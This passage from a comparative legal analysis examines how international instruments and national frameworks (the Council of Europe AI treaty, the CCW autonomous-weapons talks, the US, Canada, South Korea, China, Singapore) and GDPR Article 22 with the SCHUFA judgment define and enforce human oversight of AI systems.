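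The safeguards in Principle 1.2 should also be "consistent with the state of the art". This standard rises as methods of supervision improve, but it does not require organisations to do what nobody yet knows how to do. If no reliable method exists for supervising a thousand software agents that exchange messages, a company that runs them without one still meets this standard. Under the AI Act, the same lack of a method would be a reason to keep a high-risk system off the market, because its provider must build it so that people can effectively oversee it.

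The OECD puts the ability to challenge an output in Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, rather than in either of these principles. Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should provide information that enables people adversely affected by a system to challenge its output. The principle does not make anyone responsible for hearing the challenge, so it has no counterpart to UNESCO's designated staff member.

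### The Council of Europe: a treaty without a human oversight article

Article 8 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires "oversight", meaning supervision through institutional arrangements such as independent audits, review boards and authorities that monitor compliance. The Convention has no article headed "human oversight". Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, distinguishes this institutional supervision from human oversight in the narrower sense, where a person reviews, validates or overrules individual outputs.

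Early drafts of the treaty did contain the narrower kind. In June 2022, the chair of the negotiating committee proposed a right to human review of any decision that an AI system made or substantially informed, if the decision could affect a person's rights or interests. The proposal also gave people the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human in addition to or instead of the system. The right to review was gone by July 2023 and the option of dealing with a human by that December, leaving only a reference, in brackets, to the "importance" of human review. Negotiators removed that too in the final round. The Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights and its Parliamentary Assembly had both asked unsuccessfully for the treaty to include human review.

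The drafters met behind closed doors, so the official record doesn't explain these deletions. Amoroso cites press reports that non-member states, chiefly the United States, insisted on weaker language. Amoroso also cites critics who thought the drafters accepted it to get those states to sign.

Article 15 of the treaty that emerged requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects people's enjoyment of human rights. Human oversight appears only in the Explanatory Report, an official commentary on the treaty. According to the Report, the guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", and a human may review the decision before or after it is made. Overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. That passage closely follows a recital of the EU's AI Act. Article 26 of the Act makes these qualifications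 a duty, while the Explanatory Report offers them as part of an example.

A commentary of this kind sometimes carries legal weight. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a document that all the parties accept as related to a treaty can form part of the context used to interpret it. Government experts helped to write the Explanatory Report, and apparently no state objected to it. But the Report says it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and it uses the word "should". Amoroso concludes that the Report makes human oversight the preferred way to comply with Article 15, but not a compulsory one.

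Amoroso therefore looks for a duty in human rights law more generally. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states have positive obligations, meaning that they must actively protect people's rights as well as refrain from violating them. These include adopting effective rules to minimise foreseeable risks. The Court developed this reasoning for dangers such as hazardous industry. Amoroso argues that an AI system that makes or informs decisions about people's rights is also a foreseeable source of risk, because such systems make strange errors that even their developers can't always explain. Humans make different errors because, in his view, they understand what a decision means, while an AI system only detects statistical patterns. A person can therefore notice failures that the system can't. If no technical safeguard can do this instead, a state that has to minimise the risk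 must require human oversight. Amoroso finds support in Article 16 of the Framework Convention, which obliges the parties to address adverse effects on human rights adequately.

Under this argument, a government would breach its human rights obligations if it let an AI system stop disability payments and gave nobody the power to correct it, even though no treaty article mentions a human reviewer. Amoroso would not consider it enough to set limits in the software beforehand. He accepts review before or after the decision, but wants operators to keep control while the system is in use.

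An obvious difficulty is that the negotiators considered a right to human review and took it out, so an interpretation that puts it back gives affected people something the states had declined to promise. Amoroso can reply that the duty comes from human rights law and exists regardless of what the negotiators did. But then the Framework Convention adds little to it, and the Strasbourg court judgments he relies on most bind only members of the Council of Europe. That excludes Canada and Japan, which took part in the negotiations, although he also points to similar views among other human rights bodies.

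The European Court also generally leaves states some choice in how they meet a positive obligation, so a government could argue that it minimises the risk through strict testing, independent audits and a quick route to compensation. Amoroso answers that human judgement is irreplaceable "at present", but this is a factual claim that may be wrong or may stop being true. He also warns that time pressure and deference to superiors can reduce oversight to rubber-stamping. If an agency's overseers miss most of the errors, appointing them has not minimised the risk, and the same obligation would point towards some other safeguard. His argument makes a good case that states must have some effective protection against AI errors in matters of human rights, but a much weaker case that this protection must be a person.

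The Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It was not yet in force at the end of 2025. Its main obligations cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, and each state can choose other ways to address risks from the rest of the private sector. The treaty does not cover national defence.

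### The weapons talks: whose control?

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each type of weapon it restricts. An expert group of these states worked on elements for a possible instrument from 2024 to 2026 and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country led the talks, announced that 128 countries had agreed to the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

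The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari on an international law blog, examines the word "combination". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, as a launcher is with its missile, but the adopted wording only requires them to operate together. In a modern network, one drone's camera might find a vehicle, a distant server might classify it as a target and whichever battery is nearest might fire. The machines that make up "the system" can then change from one attack to the next, and Sari points out that they may not be known in advance. This complicates oversight,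 because a commander can hardly assign someone to supervise a system before knowing what belongs to it.

The wording on human involvement changed repeatedly. In 2025 the expert group's chair circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The chair's June 2026 draft still made human judgement and control necessary for using these weapons in line with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits the methods of war.

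Pakistan explained the terms "judgement" and "control" in 2025. Judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. It also includes setting the area, duration and target characteristics beforehand (anticipatory oversight).

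At the final session some delegations wanted "control and human judgement" instead. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who objected, because "human" would no longer apply to "control", which could then mean control by a machine without human involvement. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21, compares the June draft with the final report and attributes the removal of "human control" to the United States and others.

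The comparison in 한겨레21 also shows how many specific safeguards disappeared between June and September. The June draft would have:

- required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapons operate;
- prohibited their use where people could not anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as humanitarian law requires;
- prevented a weapon from materially changing its target or mission parameters unless a human made or approved the change;
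- limited the number of engagements that a weapon could carry out autonomously;
- required a legal review when changes to a weapon affected how it identified, selected or engaged targets.

Among the delegations that opposed these clauses, Russia, India and Israel considered terms such as "traceability" unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that the terms are already used in AI and robotics, and offered definitions suited to these weapons. Israel argued that humanitarian law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on the information available before an attack, not foresight of a weapon's actual effects. The United States considered the clause on effects redundant because it repeated the general duty to obey international law. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without objection.

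If the American argument is right, removing that clause changed nothing, since the existing law still applies. The argument is weaker for the clause on target and mission parameters, which added something to states' general duty to obey the law. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy tanks in one valley has made a judgement about tanks in that valley. If the weapon then widens its own search to trucks in the next valley, nobody has made a judgement about those trucks. The draft would have put a human in the loop for such a change, while leaving the weapon free to act within the limits already set.

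The drafts also contained a principle of retained responsibility. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement the coalition delivered in March, welcomed wording that said states could not transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. Despite the later deletions, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

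The parties had the chance to start such negotiations at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Most of them supported a binding protocol, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), at about two in the morning on the last night, states were considering whether to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

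On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. Only afterwards will states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". It also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and again called for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold is very critical of the result and thinks that states which want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW.

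### The American directive

The United States opposed a treaty mandate, but its own armed forces have had a rule on the subject since 2012. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording omits the word "control". American diplomats told the weapons talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

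The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Since the directive regulates these weapons rather than banning them, the judgement it requires can't mean approving each target. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding when, where and against what to use the weapon. A weapon could therefore comply with the directive without being under the human control over every attack demanded by the campaign group Article 36.

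Other parts of the directive are more demanding. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Exemptions include some operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else end the engagement or get further input from an operator. This resembles the CCW draft's clause on mission parameters, so the department already accepts for its own weapons the kind of limit that the expert group left out of its report. But the department can amend or waive its own directive, and other states can't enforce it.

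### The six questions applied to each text

In the table, the CCW column describes the drafts and proposals, because states have not yet agreed on an instrument.

| Question | UNESCO | OECD Principles | Framework Convention | CCW talks | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | Individuals, public authorities and the wider public | Whoever the AI actor chooses | Institutions under Article 8; trained individuals in the Explanatory Report | Humans in a military chain of command | Commanders and operators; senior officials for the reviews |
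| What do they oversee? | Grave decisions, and the choice to use AI at all | The system's behaviour, including misuse | Decisions that affect human rights | Targets, effects and limits of an attack | The use of force, and the weapon's design |
| When? | Before a grave decision takes effect; otherwise at any stage | At any stage | Before or after the decision | Before an attack and, in Pakistan's account, during it | Before development, before fielding and when using the weapon |
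| With what power? | To decide grave cases and correct others | To override, repair or decommission | To approve or overrule, in Amoroso's reading | To start, stop or change an attack, in Pakistan's account | To refuse a weapon, or to decide how to use it |
| For whose benefit? | Affected people, society and the environment | Affected people and users | People whose rights the system affects | Mainly civilians | Civilians, and commanders who need weapons to act as intended |
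| What legal effect follows? | None until a state legislates | None until a state legislates | A state that has ratified must provide effective safeguards; whether one must be human is disputed | None yet, though humanitarian law applies | A weapon that needs review can't proceed without it or a waiver; outsiders gain no rights |

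## What do national frameworks require?

National frameworks differ in whom they bind and what they require. Canada and the United States have issued binding instructions to their own government departments. South Korea has imposed duties on companies by statute. China's main texts on human control are voluntary, though it also has binding rules on online services. Singapore's framework for AI agents is also voluntary.

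### Canada: a score decides whether a human must

Since April 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has regulated how federal departments use software to make administrative decisions, or to help officials make them. These are decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit or admit a traveller to the country. Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels. In the directive's 2023 version, the levels have these consequences:

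| Level | Likely impact of the decision | Share of maximum score | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | 0–25% | The system | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | The system | Nobody in particular |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A human | The department's deputy head |
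| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Levels I and II, "Decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement." At Levels III and IV, "The final decision must be made by a human", and the process must have "specific human intervention points" before that decision. These requirements put a human in the loop for each case. The approvals in the last column add a human in command, because a senior official or a group of ministers must approve the system before the department may use it.

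The upper two levels closely match the decisions on which UNESCO wants a human to have the final say. Unlike UNESCO, Canada has a procedure for judging which decisions belong in that category, and departments must publish the result.

The procedure is less directly about reversibility than the descriptions of the levels suggest. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these points, questions about impact for 52 and the question about the type of decision for 8. A system that scored the maximum for impact and decision type but nothing elsewhere would have 60 points, or about 36 per cent. That would put it at Level II, where no human has to decide. This is an extreme case, since a system with such serious effects would normally also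 score points for using personal data. But it shows that the level measures the risk of the whole project, and the gravity of the decision is only one part of that risk.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department has reduced the risks. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of these points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. Suppose a system for assessing disability claims has 90 risk points, which is 53 per cent of the maximum and puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, which puts it at Level II, so the department no longer needs an official to decide each claim.

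This is defensible, since a well-tested system with good records and a working appeal process probably needs less supervision. The mitigation questions cover topics such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy. But none of these makes a wrongly refused claim easier to reverse, and the difficulty of reversing a decision was the reason for having a human make it.

The tool's instructions also require departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that knows little about its system may therefore get a lower level than one that has investigated it thoroughly. Departments must repeat the assessment just before the system goes into use, by which time they should know more, but a more cautious rule would still have them choose the highest-scoring option when they don't know.

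#### What the deciding human has to do

Like UNESCO's Recommendation, the 2023 wording doesn't describe what making the final decision involves. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed more specific wording. At Levels III and IV, humans would review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. At Levels I and II, the system could still decide alone, but there would be a human on the loop, who would take part in quality assurance and could override its decisions.

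The proposal would also have departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and every time a human overrides the system, and use these records to find and correct problems. Managers can also use the override records to check whether officials are reviewing the system's recommendations properly. If officials have reviewed 20,000 recommendations and changed none, either the system is very accurate or the officials are approving recommendations without checking them. A manager can find out which by re-examining a sample.

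The government amended the directive in June 2025. Under the assessment tool's guidance, updated in May 2026, the extent of human involvement still rises with the impact level.

#### Which systems and departments the directive covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. The directive covers software that only scores an applicant, recommends an option or summarises a file for the officer, and tools that screen résumés to choose candidates for interview. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision.

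Including summaries in the directive is particularly sensible. If a generative AI system leaves a medical letter out of its summary of a claim, the officer may read the summary carefully, disagree with the system's recommendation and formally make the final decision without knowing the most important fact. Because the directive covers the summary tool, the department at least has to test it and monitor its outcomes.

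Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds about 97 federal institutions, but it doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the Canadian Armed Forces or national security systems. It also excludes software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, without any judgement, and systems from before April 2020 that a department has not significantly modified. Departments can ask a government review board for exceptions to particular requirements.

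People affected by a decision should receive notice that a system was involved, an explanation that is more specific to them at the higher levels, and information about any recourse "available to them". The directive doesn't create a new right of appeal. Under the 2023 version, if a department ignores the rules, the Treasury Board chooses among the measures allowed by Canada's Financial Administration Act, so enforcement is mainly internal to the government.

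Canadian companies have no equivalent duty under a general AI law. *Canada Trends and Developments* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) describes the directive as one of the first binding rules on automated decisions by government. It also reports that the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when parliament was dissolved before the 2025 election. A new privacy bill, C-36, followed in June 2026. The directive therefore entitles a Canadian whose benefit claim scores at Level III to a human decision-maker, but it does not apply if a bank's software refuses her a loan.

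### South Korea: a short duty for companies

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies to companies. Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes its separate sets of duties for transparency, for the most powerful models and for high-impact AI. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-impact AI, which means systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in areas the Act lists. These areas include the assessment of school pupils, and the government can add others by presidential decree, according to the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

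Article 34 requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, to ensure "human management and supervision of high-impact AI", in the words of Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. It also requires a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, and documentation of all these steps.

English summaries of the phrase differ in ways that could mislead a foreign company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) also uses "management and supervision", but Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a mechanism for "human intervention and supervision". "Intervention" suggests that a person must be able to step in and change a result. The Korean words, *gwalli* and *gamdok*, mean management and supervision. A person who manages a system would normally have some power to intervene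 in it, but unlike Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the Korean statute doesn't list that power.

The phrase is most naturally read as requiring a human on the loop and somebody in command. Nothing in it requires a person to approve each result. For example, a company that sells schools an essay-grading system could comply by having a trained team monitor the grades for anomalies and correct the system when they find one, even if no teacher confirms any grade before a pupil receives it.

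The Act's enforcement decree also requires businesses to publish the name and contact details of the person who manages and supervises their high-impact AI, along with the main points of their risk management and user protection plans. A parent worried about a pupil's grade would therefore know whom to contact, but this requirement does not oblige that person to reconsider the grade.

The decree also sets the threshold for the Act's duties on the most powerful models, which Cooley reports as at least 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. The threshold is based on computation, so a small model that ranks job applicants can still be high-impact, and a very large one that writes poetry may be subject only to the duties for powerful models.

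Businesses must first judge for themselves whether their system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm their judgment, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. A government agency published practical guidelines on the day the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The guidelines explain the duties but don't have the force of the Act or the decree.

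The wording of Article 34 makes it unclear whether some important users of AI must provide human oversight. A company that sells recruitment software clearly provides high-impact AI, but an employer that buys the software to sort its own applicants doesn't obviously provide it to anybody. The human supervisor may therefore work for the seller and know nothing about the vacancy. The AI Act avoids this problem by separately requiring the deployer, in this case the employer, to appoint competent overseers.

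Enforcement is also mild. The ministry can investigate a business and order it to correct a violation, and ignoring the order can lead to a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) described a debate between critics who considered the draft decree "effectively unregulated" and others who thought it would damage Korean competitiveness. On human supervision, the first complaint seems closer to the truth, because the duty is so general that a company would struggle to prove it had cost much, and an applicant would find it just as hard to show that the company had broken it.

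### United States: oversight "suitable" for the use

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to have humans oversee AI. Some states regulate automated decisions. The main federal requirement applies to the government's own agencies and comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025.

The memorandum covers high-impact AI, whose output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This test is narrower than Canada's. Canada's directive covers software that summarises a file for a benefits officer because it assists her judgement, but an American agency could argue that the summary is not the principal basis of her decision.

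Agencies had until April 2026 to apply a set of minimum practices to high-impact AI, and must stop using a system that doesn't comply. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and training for the people who operate the system. Three features concern human oversight directly:

- Agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the particular use.
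- Where practicable, the system must have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
- People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

The first of these covers three different things but doesn't specify how much of each an agency needs. "Suitable" is as flexible as "appropriate" is in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A hospital for veterans could comply by having a doctor confirm every AI-assisted diagnosis, and an agency that uses AI to control a dam could comply by relying on an engineer who can take over.

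The 2025 memorandum gives affected people human review after a decision, a form of contestability that Article 86 of the AI Act does not provide. But it is weaker than the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024, which it replaced, because it dropped two requirements. The earlier memorandum told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them and, where practicable, to let them opt out of AI in favour of a human alternative. Someone who doesn't know that an AI system was involved may still appeal, but is unlikely to argue that the system made a mistake.

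An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. It binds agencies as an instruction from the White House, so a later administration can replace it, as this one did with its predecessor's memorandum.

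The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for voluntary use. It asks organisations to make sure that processes for human oversight are "defined, assessed, and documented". It also asks them to assign responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use.

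NIST therefore asks an organisation to decide on its own oversight and check whether it works, without prescribing whether people should be in, on or out of the loop. A company could follow this guidance and still let a chatbot answer customers without supervision, provided it had documented that decision, assessed the risk and knew who would switch the chatbot off. The OMB memorandum requires an agency to have oversight of a high-impact system unless it has a waiver, so documenting a decision to go without oversight would not be enough.

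### China: whose control?

Chinese texts on AI often use the word "controllable" (*kekong*). It can mean that a user is free to leave a conversation with a chatbot, that a company can shut down its own model, or that the state can determine what the company's model does. Chinese rules contain all three ideas, but in different documents and with very different force.

A national expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021. The norms' provision on controllability and trustworthiness states that people should have full power to make their own decisions and that AI should always remain under human control. People should be able to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction or suspend an AI system at any time. Another provision makes humans ultimately responsible,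 which resembles UNESCO's refusal to let responsibility pass to a machine.

The right to withdraw gives control to the person affected by the system, which other frameworks rarely do. The AI Act, for example, gives it to an overseer who works for the deployer. A shopper can use the right by closing a chatbot, but a driver identified by a traffic camera has no interaction to withdraw from and would not be allowed to suspend the camera's operation. The norms are also voluntary and contain no penalties, so a company that ignored a user's choice would not break the law by violating them.

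The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 by a national cybersecurity standards committee and partners, shifts the emphasis from users to developers and operators. It adds the prevention of loss of control to its governing principles and calls for human control at critical stages, so that people have the final say over what a system does. Loss of control here means that a highly capable system escapes human direction altogether. Letting a customer end a chat would not prevent this, so those who build and run the system must have the controls. This framework is also voluntary, although Chinese authorities can turn its ideas into technical standards and regulations.

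The Chinese state exercises its own control through binding rules for online services. Providers of recommendation algorithms and public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and undergo security assessments. The algorithm rules, in force since March 2022, also require providers to have mechanisms for "manual intervention" in prominent places, such as front pages and lists of trending searches. Providers must present content there that reflects mainstream values.

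That is literally human oversight, since a person supervises an automated system and can change its output. But its purpose is quite different from that of the AI Act or Canada's directive. An editor who removes a critical news story from a list of trending searches overrides the algorithm to protect public order as the government understands it, possibly against the wishes of every user reading the story. The same rules also let users switch off personalised recommendations, but when user control conflicts with the regulator's, the company answers to the regulator.

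In China's 2021 norms, control belongs largely to users, while in the 2025 framework it belongs mostly to developers and operators. The state's control, which it exercises through companies, has the strongest legal backing. "Human control" in a Chinese document therefore does not necessarily mean protection for the people an AI system affects.

### Singapore: approval at chosen checkpoints

The frameworks described so far mostly assume a system that produces a result somebody can examine, such as a score or a recommendation. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026 by its Infocomm Media Development Authority, addresses AI agents, which carry out many steps before producing a final result. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

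The first step in the framework is to limit what an agent can do before it runs. Organisations should choose suitable tasks, restrict the tools and data the agent can reach, and give it an identity so that they can trace its actions. These measures are anticipatory oversight. For example, an agent with no access to the payroll can't change anyone's salary, even if people monitor it poorly.

Its second element is to "make humans meaningfully accountable". Organisations have to divide responsibility among the people who set the agent's goals, build it, secure it and use it, and any outside suppliers. Organisations should then define checkpoints at which the agent must stop and get human approval. Suitable checkpoints come before high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive records, and before actions that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Unusual behaviour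 by the agent can also trigger a checkpoint.

Singapore's framework lets a company require human approval for some of an agent's actions and not others. For example, an agent that arranges business travel might search for flights, compare them with the company's policy and draft an itinerary on its own, then wait for the traveller's approval before paying. The traveller is in the loop for the payment and at most on the loop for the rest. Canada similarly separates decisions a system may make alone from those that need a human, but it assigns a level to the whole system rather than to each action.

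The approach depends on the organisation choosing the right checkpoints. If the travel agent sends the employee's passport details to a fraudulent website while comparing prices, the harm occurs before a human is asked to approve the payment. Several steps that look harmless can also add up to a harmful one. Whether software can reliably recognise when this happens is a technical question that can't be settled by a governance framework.

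The framework notes that people may approve requests out of habit. It recommends that organisations present requests in a form the approver can understand, train approvers to recognise common failures and regularly check whether their oversight is effective. It describes what the human should do in more detail than the Korean statute or the 2023 Canadian directive. However, a Singaporean company that ignores the framework breaks no rule by doing so, though it remains subject to the country's existing laws, for example on data protection, and cannot shift its liability to the agent.

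### The six questions applied to the five frameworks

The American column describes the OMB memorandum, and the Chinese column combines the voluntary texts with the binding rules on online services.

| Question | Canada | South Korea | United States | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | Officials; senior officials or ministers approve systems at Levels III and IV | A person named by the business | Trained agency staff; human reviewers on appeal | Users, companies and the state | People the organisation makes accountable |
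| What do they oversee? | Administrative decisions and the systems behind them | High-impact AI systems | AI that is a principal basis for significant decisions or actions | Interactions, capable systems and online content | An agent's permissions and selected actions |
| When? | Before the decision at Levels III and IV | No fixed point | During use, and afterwards on appeal | At any time for users; before launch and during operation for the state | Before the agent runs, at checkpoints and during monitoring |
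| With what power? | To make the final decision | To manage and supervise | To intervene, and to review a decision on appeal | To withdraw or suspend for users; to alter content for companies | To approve or refuse an action, and to limit the agent's access |
| For whose benefit? | Applicants and other clients of the government | Users and people whose safety or rights are at stake | People affected by agency decisions | Users, society and the state's public order | The organisation, its users and others the agent affects |
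| What legal effect follows? | Binds federal departments; the Treasury Board can act against violations | Binds businesses; fines only for ignoring an order | Binds agencies, which must stop non-compliant use or obtain a waiver | None from the voluntary texts; penalties under the online rules | None from the framework; existing laws still apply |

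## When does adding a person change which rules apply, and what can the affected person demand?

The rules described so far mostly require organisations to provide human oversight. Many laws on automated decisions, by contrast, stop applying once a person takes a real part in the decision, so an organisation can also avoid these laws by involving a reviewer in this way.

Adding a human decision-maker can leave the affected person with fewer rights. If a bank's software refuses her a loan by itself, Article 22 of the EU's GDPR lets her demand human review, give her side of the story and contest the result. If a loan officer sees the software's score but makes a real decision himself, she has none of those rights under Article 22, even if he decides badly.

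### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has objected.

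The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may let software make the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The organisation must then provide safeguards, and it faces extra limits on using sensitive data such as health records. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

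Real human participation removes all of these duties, but the rest of the GDPR still applies, including the requirement that personal data be accurate. The AI Act's duties also remain, because the European Commission considers that human involvement doesn't change a system's high-risk status. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists a recruitment agent that ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails as triggering both Article 22 and the high-risk rules. If a recruiter properly assessed every candidate, the employer could avoid Article 22 but not the high-risk rules, and a rejected candidate could still ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act once that right applies.

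The EU's data protection authorities explained how much human participation is enough in their guidelines on automated decisions, finalised in 2018. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them doesn't count. This is close to the reading of "solely" that Bygrave had proposed for the 1995 directive, but the guidelines add the points about competence and data.

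The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data, is more suspicious of human reviewers. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that human supervision alone does not stop a decision from being automated. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it, the process is in effect automated. Some writers call this "quasi-automation". One of the EDPS's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

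When operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is automated and to arrange oversight accordingly. This would remove most of what an organisation gains by adding a nominal reviewer. But the EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation and does not classify every recommendation system as an automated decision-maker. A bank would not break the law merely by ignoring the presumption.

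### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

The guidelines assume that it is clear which step is the decision. It is less clear when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The CJEU dealt with this situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

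OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law if only the bank made a "decision", because SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it. The court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

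The CJEU answered yes, where the third party "draws strongly" on the score. It went through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the court treated the condition as met.
- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

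The CJEU added that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Scoring of this kind is therefore prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law on credit scoring validly authorised such scoring.

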